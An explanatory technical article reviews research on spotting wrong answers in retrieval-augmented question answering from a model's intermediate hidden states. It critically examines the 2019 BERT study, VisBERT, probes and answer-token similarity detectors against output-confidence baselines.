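# Using intermediate layer representations to detect errors in retrieval-augmented question answering

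## Answering from retrieved text: layers, hidden states and output confidence

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a language model answers a question using documents fetched by a search step. This lets the model use text that is newer or more specialised than its training data. But the model can rely on the wrong passage, or overlook the right one, and still give an answer that sounds as confident as a correct one. The model computes a long list of numbers for every word it reads. Since 2019, researchers have examined whether these numbers can be used to detect an error before the answer is complete, and whether they are more informative than the probabilities the model assigns to its own output.

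### One question, from search to answer

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) uses a question about an American soap opera as its opening example: "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?" Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, answers correctly from memory (Steve Burton). It answers incorrectly when the question follows a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper Barrett.

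Before any question arrives, a typical system splits the document collection into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too and retrieves the nearest chunks. Often a second model, the reranker, then reorders these chunks by relevance to the question and passes on only the best. The reader is the model that receives the question and the remaining chunks and produces the answer.

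The reader works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, and each layer in turn revises that vector. A hidden state is a token's vector after a given layer. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, so a 500-token prompt produces 20,000 hidden states, each with 5,120 numbers.

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block, and each adds its result to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Attention moves information between tokens. For the token at position i, it computes a weight a(i, j) for every position j that the token can attend to, with the weights summing to one, and adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to their weights. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately, so the name "Gerhardt" in the passage can reach the position where the answer begins only through attention.

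Models differ in depth, so it helps to divide their layers into early, middle and late thirds. In Llama-2-13B, the early layers are 1 to 13, the middle layers 14 to 27 and the late layers 28 to 40. In the base version of BERT, a 12-layer model that Google released in 2018, the thirds are layers 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12.

After the last layer, a generative model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Yoran and colleagues write the probability of a text x as the product over i of p(xᵢ | R; x₍<ᵢ₎), where R is the retrieved text and x₍<ᵢ₎ is the sequence of tokens before xᵢ. The retrieved text is additional input that the model can ignore, and what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge) also affects every probability.

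An extractive reader, such as BERT fine-tuned for the task, selects its answer from the supplied text. It scores each token as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer, then marks the span with the best combined score, so any wrong name it gives must appear in the passage. In BERT, attention runs in both directions, and the question, evidence and answer all have hidden states at every layer before the reader selects a span, because they are all in the input. In most generative models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the documents come before the question, the hidden states of the document tokens therefore don't depend on the question. The answer has no hidden states until the model starts to write it.

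### How the answer goes wrong

Errors can occur at any of these stages, and only some occur inside the reader. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a full system with chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation, and sorted its mistakes into 16 types. On the English part of DragonBall, a test set covering finance, law and medicine, the system answered 832 of 3,108 questions incorrectly. Four kinds of error matter for hidden states, and the table pairs each with the closest of the 16 types, though some matches are loose.

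| Error | Closest type in Leung and colleagues | Their example | Main type in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search misses the gold document (the one that contains the answer) | Missed Retrieval | A question about two companies; every top chunk concerns only one | 229 of 832 |
| The reader uses the wrong supporting fact | Low Precision | Chunks that mention New York lead to "the New York Stock Exchange" for a company whose exchange the documents never give | 6 |
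| The reader ignores the documents | Parametric Overreliance | A sum based on general financial knowledge, where the right response was that the documents do not say | 4 |
| The reader misreads the right document | Misinterpretation | Facts about two defendants run together, so that one gets a right of appeal in place of a sentence | 178 |

A language model sorted the errors with only moderate accuracy. On 377 errors that the researchers also labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 57.8% of the time for the responsible stage and 40.3% of the time for the exact type. It attributed 122 of these errors to the reader, while the researchers attributed 93. The count for ignoring the documents is also small largely because the test questions concern companies and court cases that a model is unlikely to have met in training. On questions about famous people or places, a model has far more knowledge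 from training that it could use instead of the documents.

Leung and colleagues repaired the system by cutting documents at sentence boundaries and passing more chunks to the reader. Total errors fell from 832 to 534, but generation errors rose from 272 to 288, going from a third of the total to more than half. Better search removes search errors but leaves the reader's own errors, which are the ones that examining the reader's internal representations might catch.

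Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, offer a coarser split that has the advantage of adding up. With simplified letters, their formula for the chance of a wrong answer is

P(wrong) = (1 − r)(h + e) + r(1 − g·k)

Here r is the chance that the search returns a document without the correct answer. When the document contains the correct answer, h is the chance that the reader gives an answer found nowhere in the document, and e is the chance that it extracts the wrong part. When the document lacks the correct answer, k is the chance that the reader answers from outside the document, and g is the chance that such an answer is right. With invented values of r = 0.2, h = 0.05, e = 0.1, k = 0.5 and g = 0.4, the system fails on 0.12 + 0.16 = 28% of questions.

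The last term, which Li and colleagues call a lucky guess, is a correct answer that does not depend on the documents. A detector that learns to separate right answers from wrong ones should accept a lucky guess, but one that learns to spot unsupported answers should flag it. A good score on one task is therefore little evidence of a good score on the other.

Li and colleagues also compared two search set-ups that returned much of the same text, on questions where both had supplied the correct answer. Roughly three in ten of the extraction errors made with one set-up disappeared with the other, so the surrounding text, and not just the gold passage, affects whether the reader finds the answer.

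In 2023, Yoran and colleagues examined by hand cases where Llama-2-13B had answered correctly without retrieval but failed with it. They looked at 40 cases per setting, so the percentages are rough. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases when the passage came from low in the search results, but in only 37% when it was a random passage retrieved for another question. Most of the errors with random passages were therefore answers that the passage did not contain. A simple check on whether the answer appears in the passage would miss wrong answers that the passage contains, and would catch the others only by also flagging every correct answer that the model knew from training but the passage lacked.

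Current models are much stronger but still make mistakes when given the right text. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for nine models on 1,452 questions about PDF documents. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 81.7% when it received exactly the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence (the gold pages), and 74.9% when a search step chose three pages. Partly correct answers count half, so the shortfall from 100% is not exactly the share of wrong answers. For the Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the gap between the two settings was small when the search had found all the gold pages. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models often cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

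Some of this difficulty comes from misreading the pages, which were given as images. On tables from financial reports, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 68.5% when the researchers added a typed copy of the tables. Models do better with plain text, but they still make mistakes. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which requires reasoning over 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of documents, Kimi K3 (Max) has the top score, 88.7%. In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models the gold passages from intelligence reports and found that answering remained difficult, especially for questions about inference and risk.

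### Probes and projections

People can't interpret a hidden state by looking at it, so researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state v and returns the probability that the answer is wrong. The simplest probe is logistic regression, p(wrong) = σ(w·v + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. To train it, researchers run the reader on questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They fit w and b on some of the questions and test the probe on the rest. Repeating this for each layer shows at what depth the error signal appears. If the chosen token is the last one in the prompt, the probe can flag a likely error before the model starts generating its answer.

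It is easy to conclude too much from a probe's accuracy. A probe with 5,120 weights and a few hundred training examples can fit noise, which is why testing on held-out questions matters. A probe that passes that test may still have learned to recognise hard topics or long documents rather than errors. Even if those explanations are ruled out, the result shows only that the hidden state contains information about errors, not that the reader model uses it.

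Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the hidden states spread most, then the direction at right angles to it with the next-largest spread. Each token is plotted by its coordinates along these two directions. The tokens of the question, the supporting fact and the answer may drift into separate groups as the layers go by. If they stay in one cluster instead, the hidden states are stuck representations, a pattern that matters from the 2019 work on BERT onwards. The plots are suggestive but lose a lot of information, because they reduce 768 coordinates in the base version of BERT, or 5,120 in Llama-2-13B, to two. Groups that overlap in the plot can be far apart in a direction it leaves out.

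### Output confidence, and how to score a detector

Output confidence, an alternative that takes less computation, is any score that comes from the model's final output. The most direct score is token probability. If the model gives the first token of its answer a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.95, the answer scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Multiplying more terms lowers the score of long answers, so researchers often average over the length. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is zero when one token has all the probability. A third method samples several answers to the same question and counts how many agree in meaning. This avoids penalising a model for phrasing the same answer in different ways, but takes several times the computation. Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is.

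All of these scores can fail in the same way. A reader that copies "Gerhardt" from the passage may do so with high probability, in every sample, because the passage makes that name the likely continuation. Hidden states might do better because the probabilities for the next token depend only on the final token's hidden state after the last layer, while a probe can also use earlier layers and other tokens. Experiments are needed to show whether this extra information is useful, and a probe is worth using only if it beats these simpler scores on the same questions.

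AUROC is the standard measure for comparing detectors. It is the probability that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random right one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector scores two wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

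AUROC depends only on how scores rank the answers, so it can be used to compare a probe with an entropy score even though their scales differ. It does not show which threshold to use for flagging answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector above catches one wrong answer, misses the other and raises one false alarm, a weaker result than its AUROC of 0.83 suggests.

### Two limits on the experiments

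Reading a model's hidden states requires access to its weights. Outsiders can sample answers from Claude Opus 5.5 or ask how confident it is, but they cannot fit a probe to its layers, so published work relies mostly on open-weight models. These models are not always far behind closed ones. In tests by Sourati and colleagues, Meta's open-weight MUSE Glimmer 30B scored 73.9% with the gold pages, about eight points below the best closed model. Still, applying results from open-weight models to closed ones is an extrapolation.

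Many experiments also supply fixed passages instead of running a live search, much as Sourati and colleagues did in their gold-page setting. Researchers then know which document is the gold one, and they can add or remove distracting documents, which resemble the question but do not support the right answer. This setup also removes the search failures that made up a large part of the errors Leung and colleagues counted, so a detector that does well on fixed passages has not yet been tested on the mixture of documents that a real search returns.

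## The 2019 BERT study that saw errors in early layers

Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, gave BERT questions together with passages of text and followed every token through every layer. They concluded that "prediction errors can be recognized in the vector representations of even early layers". The passages were fixed and there was no search step, so every error in the study came from BERT itself. The paper describes vividly how BERT fails, but its evidence that the failures are visible in early layers is much weaker.

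At the time, many researchers tried to explain such models by looking at attention weights. Van Aken and colleagues argued that hidden states hold equally valuable information. Later work on retrieval-augmented answering supports this claim. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), classifiers that used hidden states did better than those that used attention weights in almost all the models.

### Models, datasets and scores

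The researchers fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT-base on SQuAD and bAbI, and the 24-layer BERT-large on HotpotQA, a harder dataset. As a secondary check, they also fine-tuned OpenAI's small GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters.

SQuAD has about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a span of the passage. Most of its questions need little more than matching words and phrases that differ slightly between question and text. bAbI is a set of 20 artificial toy tasks with a vocabulary of 230 words. One of its questions, "What is Emily afraid of?", comes with eight short sentences, and the reader must combine "Emily is a wolf" with "Wolves are afraid of cats".

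HotpotQA has 112,000 questions that need information from several places in the text. Its distractor setting is the closest of the three datasets to retrieval-augmented question answering, because the model receives about 900 words of supporting facts mixed with distracting text. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the researchers cut the distracting text by a factor of 2.7. They also ran an easier version that supplied only the supporting facts.

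| Dataset | BERT | GPT-2 small | Earlier baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.9 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| HotpotQA with distracting text | 56.8 | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| HotpotQA, supporting facts only | 80.4 | 64.6 | 66.0 |
| bAbI | 93.4 | 99.9 | 42.0 |

BERT scored 23.6 points lower on HotpotQA when distracting text was present, although the longer input may account for some of that. But the paper's main examples come from SQuAD and bAbI, where BERT seldom failed. The one failure it shows in detail is from SQuAD, so the text that misled BERT was another sentence in the same Wikipedia passage, not a separate distracting document.

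### Pictures and probes

To make the pictures, the researchers drew random right and wrong answers from the test sets, saved the hidden state of every token after every layer, and reduced each hidden state to two coordinates. They tried three reduction methods and chose PCA because it gave the most distinct clusters. This choice makes the illustration clear, but it also favours pictures in which the groups look well separated.

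Clusters in a two-dimensional plot may not exist in the full space, so the researchers also ran k-means on the hidden states. This algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The groups corresponded to those in the plots. This check is weak, however, because the researchers chose k for each layer by counting the clusters in the PCA plot, and k-means will divide even points with no clusters into k groups.

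The probes give numbers. Three of them test general language skills: labelling names, linking mentions of the same thing, and classifying the relation between two things. A fourth identifies the type of question. The fifth, the supporting-fact probe, matters most here. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tuned BERT processes the question and the passage.
2. The researchers take the hidden states of one sentence's tokens after layer n and pool them into a single vector of fixed length.
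3. A small classifier with two layers of its own predicts from this vector whether the sentence is a supporting fact for the question.
4. They repeat this for every layer, and again for a BERT that has had no fine-tuning.

HotpotQA and bAbI come with labels for the supporting facts. For SQuAD, the researchers treated the sentence containing the answer as the supporting fact and left out passages with only one sentence.

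This probe measures whether a layer holds information about which sentence is relevant, not whether BERT is about to answer wrongly. Van Aken and colleagues did not train a probe on right and wrong answers, and their probe results compare layers and datasets without separating the questions BERT got right from those it got wrong. Their evidence about errors therefore comes only from the pictures.

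### Four phases on the way to an answer

The question in the main example is "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" The first sentence of the passage names detention as one of the most common punishments in schools in several countries, including these two. The rest explains what detention involves.

In the early layers, tokens group by topic. In the picture of the second layer, words about school form one cluster and words about countries form another. Older systems such as Word2Vec, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, produce similar groups.

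In the middle layers, tokens group by how the passage connects them. "Detention" and "schools" now cluster with the names of the countries that use the punishment. Van Aken and colleagues call this phase entity matching.

The question's tokens then move into the same region as the tokens of the supporting fact. In the last layers most of these clusters dissolve, and in the final layer "detention", which BERT marks as the answer, is separated from all the other tokens. Other candidate answers are sometimes separated too.

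The bAbI example goes through the same phases. "Emily" first clusters with "wolf" and "Wolves", and then the question's tokens cluster with "Wolves are afraid of cats" but not with "Emily is a wolf", although the answer depends on both. At the end, "cats" separates from the other tokens. Distance between a supporting fact and the question is therefore not in itself a sign of error.

The order of the phases fits what other researchers found. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed BERT for the steps of traditional language software and found them in the expected sequence, from parts of speech through names to links between mentions of the same entity. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) confirmed the rough sequence in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but found that information is spread over more layers than the peak of a probe's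 accuracy suggests.

A probe can also find information in a layer where the model uses it little. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by deleting a property from one layer at a time and measuring how much worse BERT's word predictions became. Probes could read coarse part-of-speech information from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but deleting it worsened predictions most at layer 11 of 12.

Some of the matching between question and supporting fact could occur even if BERT had not identified the relevant sentence. Van Aken and colleagues show that tokens from the same sentence can still be close together well into the network because of the position information BERT receives at the start, so a supporting fact may form a tight group just because it is one sentence. The first sentence of the detention passage also repeats "common", "UK" and "Ireland" from the question, and these shared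 words alone could bring the sentence and the question closer together.

### Confident errors and low-confidence errors

Van Aken and colleagues describe two patterns in wrong answers. In one, BERT is reasonably confident in a candidate, and the phases look much as they do for a correct answer but centre on the wrong text. In their SQuAD example, BERT answers "lectures" because the question's tokens cluster with the sentence containing that word, while the true supporting fact does not stand out from the rest of the passage. This pattern suggests where the mistake came from, which the output probabilities can't do. Other confident errors begin when BERT links a pronoun or name to the wrong thing.

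When BERT's confidence is low, which is common when its answer is far from the right one, the phases do not appear. Each layer still changes the hidden states, but most tokens stay in a single cluster. Sometimes the topic groups from the first phase last into the late layers. Later researchers tried to measure these stuck representations.

The two patterns differ greatly in how useful they would be to a detector. The error in the "lectures" picture is visible only to someone who knows which sentence is the true supporting fact, and a user of a real system does not have that label. Without it, the picture shows a question matched to a sentence and an answer that stands apart, just as it would for a correct answer. Stuck representations are visible without the label, but van Aken and colleagues associate them with low confidence, so BERT's output probabilities may already flag those answers.

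### VisBERT and a repeat on a smaller model

The same team turned its method into a browser tool, *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020). Users pick one of the three fine-tuned BERT readers, enter a question and a passage, and move a slider through the layers. Colours mark the question, the supporting fact, the predicted answer and the remaining text. Users can add a distracting sentence and see whether the question's tokens move towards it.

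The tool computes a new PCA for every layer of every example, so users can compare how tokens are grouped from one layer to the next, but not where each token is positioned. The tool can mark the supporting fact in a user's own example only if the user enters the correct answer. This suits someone investigating a known error, but not someone who wants to find out whether an answer is wrong.

The 2020 paper also distinguishes between kinds of failure. When the wrong answer is of the same type as the right one, such as one place name instead of another, it is often because BERT matched the question to the wrong fact. When even the type is wrong, the phases often break down completely, and every layer shows either a mostly uniform cloud or slight rearrangements of the first topic groups. In intermediate cases, the clusters become blurrier as confidence falls. The paper suggests using these signs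 to predict a model's certainty from early layers, but leaves that to future work.

A thesis, *Subjective Question Answering* (2020), made the same kind of pictures for DistilBERT, a smaller BERT with six layers, using questions about customer reviews. It shows one random example of a correct answer and one of a failure. When the model correctly answered "how was the end?", the question and answer tokens had separated from the rest of the review by layer 4. When it failed on "what is the quality of the chicken?", the tokens of the correct answer did not cluster together or separate from the rest. The contrast was clearest in the top three layers. The thesis and *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers* (2020) then replaced the pictures with a measure of how similar the answer's tokens are.

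### How early the errors appear

The claim about early layers depends partly on what "early" means. In 2019, van Aken and colleagues wrote that in the "lectures" example, BERT had matched the question to the wrong fact "in early layers". In the *VisBERT* paper, they placed this kind of matching in the third quarter of the network, which is layers 7 to 9 of 12, or 13 to 18 of 24. These layers come before the answer, but they are in the middle and late thirds of the model. For confident errors, the pictures therefore support a claim about the layers before the last few, but not about the first third.

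The supporting-fact probe's results support the same conclusion. Its accuracy on SQuAD and bAbI rises from layer to layer, and van Aken and colleagues report that BERT separates relevant from irrelevant sentences in the last layers. The hidden states in early layers hold much less information about which sentence matters, so they seem unlikely to show reliably when BERT has chosen the wrong one.

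The probe's results are weakest on HotpotQA, the dataset most like real retrieval. In the first five of 24 layers, it predicts the more common class for every sentence. If nine out of ten sentences were irrelevant, a probe could be right 90% of the time this way without finding a relevant one. Even in later layers the probe never becomes very accurate, and fine-tuning barely improves it. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that BERT scores low on HotpotQA because it can't identify the right supporting facts. This link between hidden states and failure is plausible, but it concerns the dataset as a whole and can't show which answers are wrong.

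Fine-tuning also leaves the early layers largely unchanged. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that it mainly affects BERT's top layers, and that SQuAD seems to require only shallow changes. The early layers of a SQuAD reader are therefore close to those of a BERT that was never trained to answer questions. Any sign of a coming error in these layers probably reflects how difficult the text is, or how well its wording fits the question, more than a decision about the answer.

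Stuck representations are a better candidate for an early sign, since the phases fail from the start. But the first phase consists of topic groups whether BERT later succeeds or fails, so an observer can tell that the model is stuck only in the middle layers, once the second phase should have begun.

The study also gives no detection rate, which is the larger gap. Van Aken and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers they looked at, how many showed either pattern, or how many correct answers also looked stuck. The last number matters a great deal because correct answers are far more common. If BERT answered 88 of 100 questions correctly, and half of the 12 wrong answers looked stuck but only one in ten of the correct ones did, a detector that flagged every stuck case would catch 6 errors and raise about 9 false alarms.

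The researchers also did not compare the pictures with BERT's output confidence. This would have taken almost no extra work, since BERT computes its confidence for every answer. The comparison is especially important because they describe the patterns in terms of confidence. If tokens stay in one cluster mainly when the output probabilities are low, the clusters could indicate errors accurately but add nothing to the score BERT already provides.

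### Tests with other methods

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, replaced visual inspection with an intervention. At each layer of a 24-layer BERT-large fine-tuned on SQuAD, a small classifier used the hidden states up to that layer to predict which input tokens were unnecessary for the answer. The researchers then replaced those tokens with an uninformative vector and ran BERT again to check whether the answer stayed the same.

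One of their questions asks where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The passage says they practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. The classifier needs 13 to 16 layers to drop the hotel, a wrong candidate from the same sentence as the right answer. On average, it drops proper nouns only after layer 14. So rival answers remain candidates past the middle of BERT-large, which agrees better with the third quarter named in the *VisBERT* paper than with the early layers named in the 2019 study.

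When BERT answered wrongly, the classifier still kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT may still be treating the right answer as a plausible option in these cases. A detector could use the presence of a competing answer to help identify confident errors, but to rely on this, one would also need to know how often the classifier keeps a competing answer when BERT is right.

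*Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) examines a SQuAD question about how many times the Broncos had appeared in the Super Bowl. The answer is "eight", but the passage also contains "four", the number of teams with eight appearances. The representations of the two numbers stay very close together in all 12 layers of BERT-base, and the researchers could not find the layer that separates them. BERT still answers correctly, so anyone who treated clear separation as the sign of a correct answer would have wrongly flagged this one as an error.

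Other questions with numerical answers show a similar pattern. Ramnath and colleagues scored how much each passage word contributed to the answer at each layer, then counted how many of the five highest-scoring words were numbers. On SQuAD, the relative share of numbers rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last, so BERT gave more weight to possible wrong answers in later layers. It still matched the correct answer exactly on 87.35% of these questions.

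Ramnath and colleagues' results also conflict with the timing of the four phases. Question words that appear in the passage make up 22.9% of the top five words in the first layer on SQuAD and 12.0% in the last, and in the late-layer plots the question's tokens move away from the answer and its surroundings. They conclude that the question and the passage interact from the start. This could mean that a mismatch is visible earlier than the supporting-fact probe suggests, or only that BERT recognises the same word in two places. Their scores can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because they measure how much a word matters, not whether BERT has picked the right sentence.

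### GPT-2 and newer models

Van Aken and colleagues checked whether their findings extend beyond BERT by making the same kind of plots for GPT-2. They hid the first token because in most layers it lies so far from the others that it would have dominated the plot. On the Emily question, the last layer separates the question and the supporting fact from the other sentences, but it also separates the irrelevant sentence "Sheep are afraid of wolves". The answer, "cats", stays with its sentence. Yet GPT-2 scored 99.9 on bAbI, higher than BERT, so a model can evidently do very well on this task without BERT's clean final phase.

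They took the result as a sign that their analysis applies to other transformers, though they ran no probes on GPT-2. GPT-2's structure is another reason for caution. Like most generative models, it attends only to earlier tokens, and the question usually came first in this set-up, so any matching had to happen in the passage's tokens.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes a different set of stages for newer models, in which they first combine word pieces, then build up features from context, then turn those features into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpen the choice. While the features build up, probes become much more accurate, but the model makes little progress towards its next token. On this account, a middle layer could hold a lot of information relevant to an error before the model has settled on an answer.

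In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tested at which layer an answer forms in four open models. The 2,256 questions were closed-book, so the results concern recall from training, not reading. At each layer, Rana averaged the hidden states of all questions that received the same answer, then checked whether a new question's hidden state was closest to the average for its own answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate jumped from 32% at layer 14 of 32 to 71% at layer 15. The other models had similar jumps, some as late as 71% of the way through their layers.

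Rana then shifted the models' hidden states on wrongly answered questions towards the average for the right answer. This corrected at most 1% of the errors when done before the jump, but between 83% and 97% when done at 90% of depth. Some information about the coming answer was present before the jump, since the success rate there was well above what the wording of the question alone could explain. But the models did not seem to use it in a way that this kind of shift could change.

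Newer models also make errors that resemble stuck representations, but in late layers. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) examined multiple-choice questions in a 28-layer version of DeepSeek-R1. Each layer has 28 attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel, and the researchers recorded which option each head matched best. In the first layer, all 28 heads match option A best, whatever the right answer is. On a correctly answered question, 22 of the 28 heads match the right option best by the layer about 82% of the way through the model. On a wrongly answered question, no option is the best match for more than about half of the heads after the 65% point. This failure resembles BERT's low-confidence errors, in which no answer separates from the others either.

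The result closest to the 2019 claim comes from *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering* (2024), which compared hidden states for correct and incorrect answers in three 7-billion-parameter models, including LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. It names layers 9 to 16 as the most likely weak points. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers, so this range runs from just over a quarter of the way through the model to halfway. The comparison uses the average similarity between groups of answers, so it indicates where right and wrong answers differ as groups, but not how reliably a detector could classify a single answer.

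## Similarity between answer tokens as a sign of a correct answer

In van Aken and colleagues' pictures of BERT, the tokens of a correct answer tend to lie close together and apart from the rest of the passage. Van Aken and colleagues had not measured this closeness or tested whether it could be used to detect correct answers. Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva did both, over hundreds of questions, in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers* (2020).

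They used DistilBERT, whose six layers divide into early (1 and 2), middle (3 and 4) and late (5 and 6). They fine-tuned it separately on SQuAD and on SubjQA, a set of questions about customer reviews in six areas, including books, films and restaurants. As in the 2019 study, the passages were fixed, with no search step.

### How the measure works

1. DistilBERT processes the question and the passage, and the researchers save every token's hidden state after one layer. An input of 200 tokens gives a table with 200 rows and 768 columns.
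2. They run PCA on this table and keep as many directions as they need to preserve 95% of the variance. They treat the rest as noise.
3. They take the rows that belong to the answer and compute the cosine similarity of every pair, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.
4. They average over the pairs, then repeat the procedure for the other layers.

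For an answer of T tokens, the score is 2/(T² − T) times the sum of cos(hⱼ, hₖ) over all pairs with j < k. Suppose PCA keeps two dimensions and an answer has three tokens, at (3, 4), (4, 3) and (0, 5). The three similarities are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, so the score is 2.36/3, or about 0.79. In an answer this short, a single token can change the score substantially. If the third token were at (−4, 3) instead, the similarities would be 0.96, 0 and −0.28, and the score would drop to 0.23.

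PCA normally starts by subtracting the average of all the tokens, so these vectors point outwards from that average. A high score therefore means that the answer's tokens lie in the same direction from the average, which looks roughly like a separate cluster in a plot. A one-token answer has no pairs, so it gets no score. The researchers excluded such answers, although many factual questions have them.

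### Where the gap begins

The table gives the average score of right answers minus the average score of wrong answers on the two test sets. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

| Layer | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.031 | −0.034* |
| 2 | +0.021 | −0.031* |
| 3 | +0.028 | −0.020 |
| 4 | +0.023 | +0.109* |
| 5 | +0.094* | +0.133* |
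| 6 | +0.095* | +0.129* |

On SQuAD the signal appears only in the late layers, and on SubjQA it begins in the second of the two middle layers, so neither result supports the claim that errors are visible early. In the first two layers on SubjQA, wrong answers even score slightly higher than correct ones. Muttenthaler suggests in a related thesis, *Subjective Question Answering*, that the first-layer difference may be an artefact. On the SQuAD development set, layers 3 and 4 also had significant gaps (0.054 and 0.061), but these shrank by half or more on the test set and were no longer significant.

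This sign appears closer to the third quarter of the network, as in the *VisBERT* paper. Earlier layers could still contain other signs of a correct answer, because the score measures only the average similarity between answer tokens. A probe trained on the full hidden states could find signs that this average misses.

Two of the paper's examples show how the similarity between answer tokens typically changes across layers. For "great bathroom", a correct answer about a hotel, the scores in layers 1 to 6 are 0.06, 0.14, 0.29, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.55. For a question about Eisenhower's view of communism, which DistilBERT got wrong, they are 0.07, 0.16, 0.26, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.20. The scores for the two answers are almost the same through layer 3.

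Most right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart. According to the thesis, 64% of right answers on SubjQA score above 0.5 at layer 5, but so do 29% of wrong ones. A detector that flagged every answer scoring 0.5 or below would catch 71% of the errors but wrongly flag 36% of the right answers. Answer length could contribute to the gap, since longer answers mix more kinds of words. The significance tests don't control for length.

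A more serious problem is that the researchers seem to have scored the true answer, whereas a working detector has to score the answer the model chose. The thesis repeatedly describes the score as taken over the true answer, as does the paper's plot of the similarities. The answer listed for the Eisenhower question, "atheistic", also looks like the true one, since Eisenhower did call communism atheistic. The true and chosen answers are the same when DistilBERT is right, but when it is wrong, a low score for the true answer shows only that the model did not single out text it failed to choose. The tokens it did choose might be clustered as tightly as those of a correct answer, as in the confident errors of the 2019 study.

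### From a gap to a detector

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict whether an answer was right. Its basic "raw" input was the average and standard deviation of the pairwise similarities at each layer, 12 numbers in total. Two variants also used the share of training answers whose score was within 0.1 of the new answer's score. They computed this share separately for right and wrong training answers, then blended the two, giving more weight to the group whose average was closer to the new score. The "weighted" variant multiplied the raw numbers by this blended share, and the "concatenated" variant added it as an extra input.

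They report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 for right answers and the F1 for wrong ones. F1 for a class combines precision (the share of answers assigned to the class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's members that the detector finds). A detector that always predicts the more common class therefore has a macro F1 below 50.

| Input to the detector | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
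| None (always the more common class) | 45.65 | 42.11 |
| Average hidden states of question and answer | 63.62 | 46.44 |
| Heuristics | 87.23 | 61.90 |
| Similarity, raw | 49.19 | 69.36 |
| Similarity, weighted | 63.63 | 58.44 |
| Similarity, concatenated | 55.28 | 68.14 |
| Heuristics + raw | 87.90 | 74.56 |
| Heuristics + weighted | 88.43 | 72.29 |
| Heuristics + concatenated | 88.33 | 76.42 |
| Weighted, using the true label | 78.58 | 83.38 |
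| Concatenated, using the true label | 69.14 | 90.46 |

On SQuAD, raw similarity does little better than always guessing the same class, and adding similarity to the heuristics gains 1.2 points at most. Similarity is much more useful on SubjQA, where it beats the heuristics alone and raises their score from 61.90 to 76.42 when added to them. The best variant also differs between the datasets, so anyone applying the method to new documents would not know which variant to use.

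Most of the nine heuristics measure the answer's length or its word overlap with the question, but one is the cosine similarity between the average last-layer hidden states of the question and the answer. The paper reports no result without this heuristic, so the 87.23 can't be credited to surface features alone.

A user could not obtain the results in the last two rows, because they depend on already knowing whether each test answer is right, which is what the method is supposed to predict. The researchers looked up right answers in the distribution for right answers and wrong answers in the distribution for wrong ones. They intended this as a ceiling, and took the 90.46 to mean that better approximations might predict mistakes "almost faultlessly". But the input may reveal the label, in which case the ceiling is weak evidence of what similarity could achieve.

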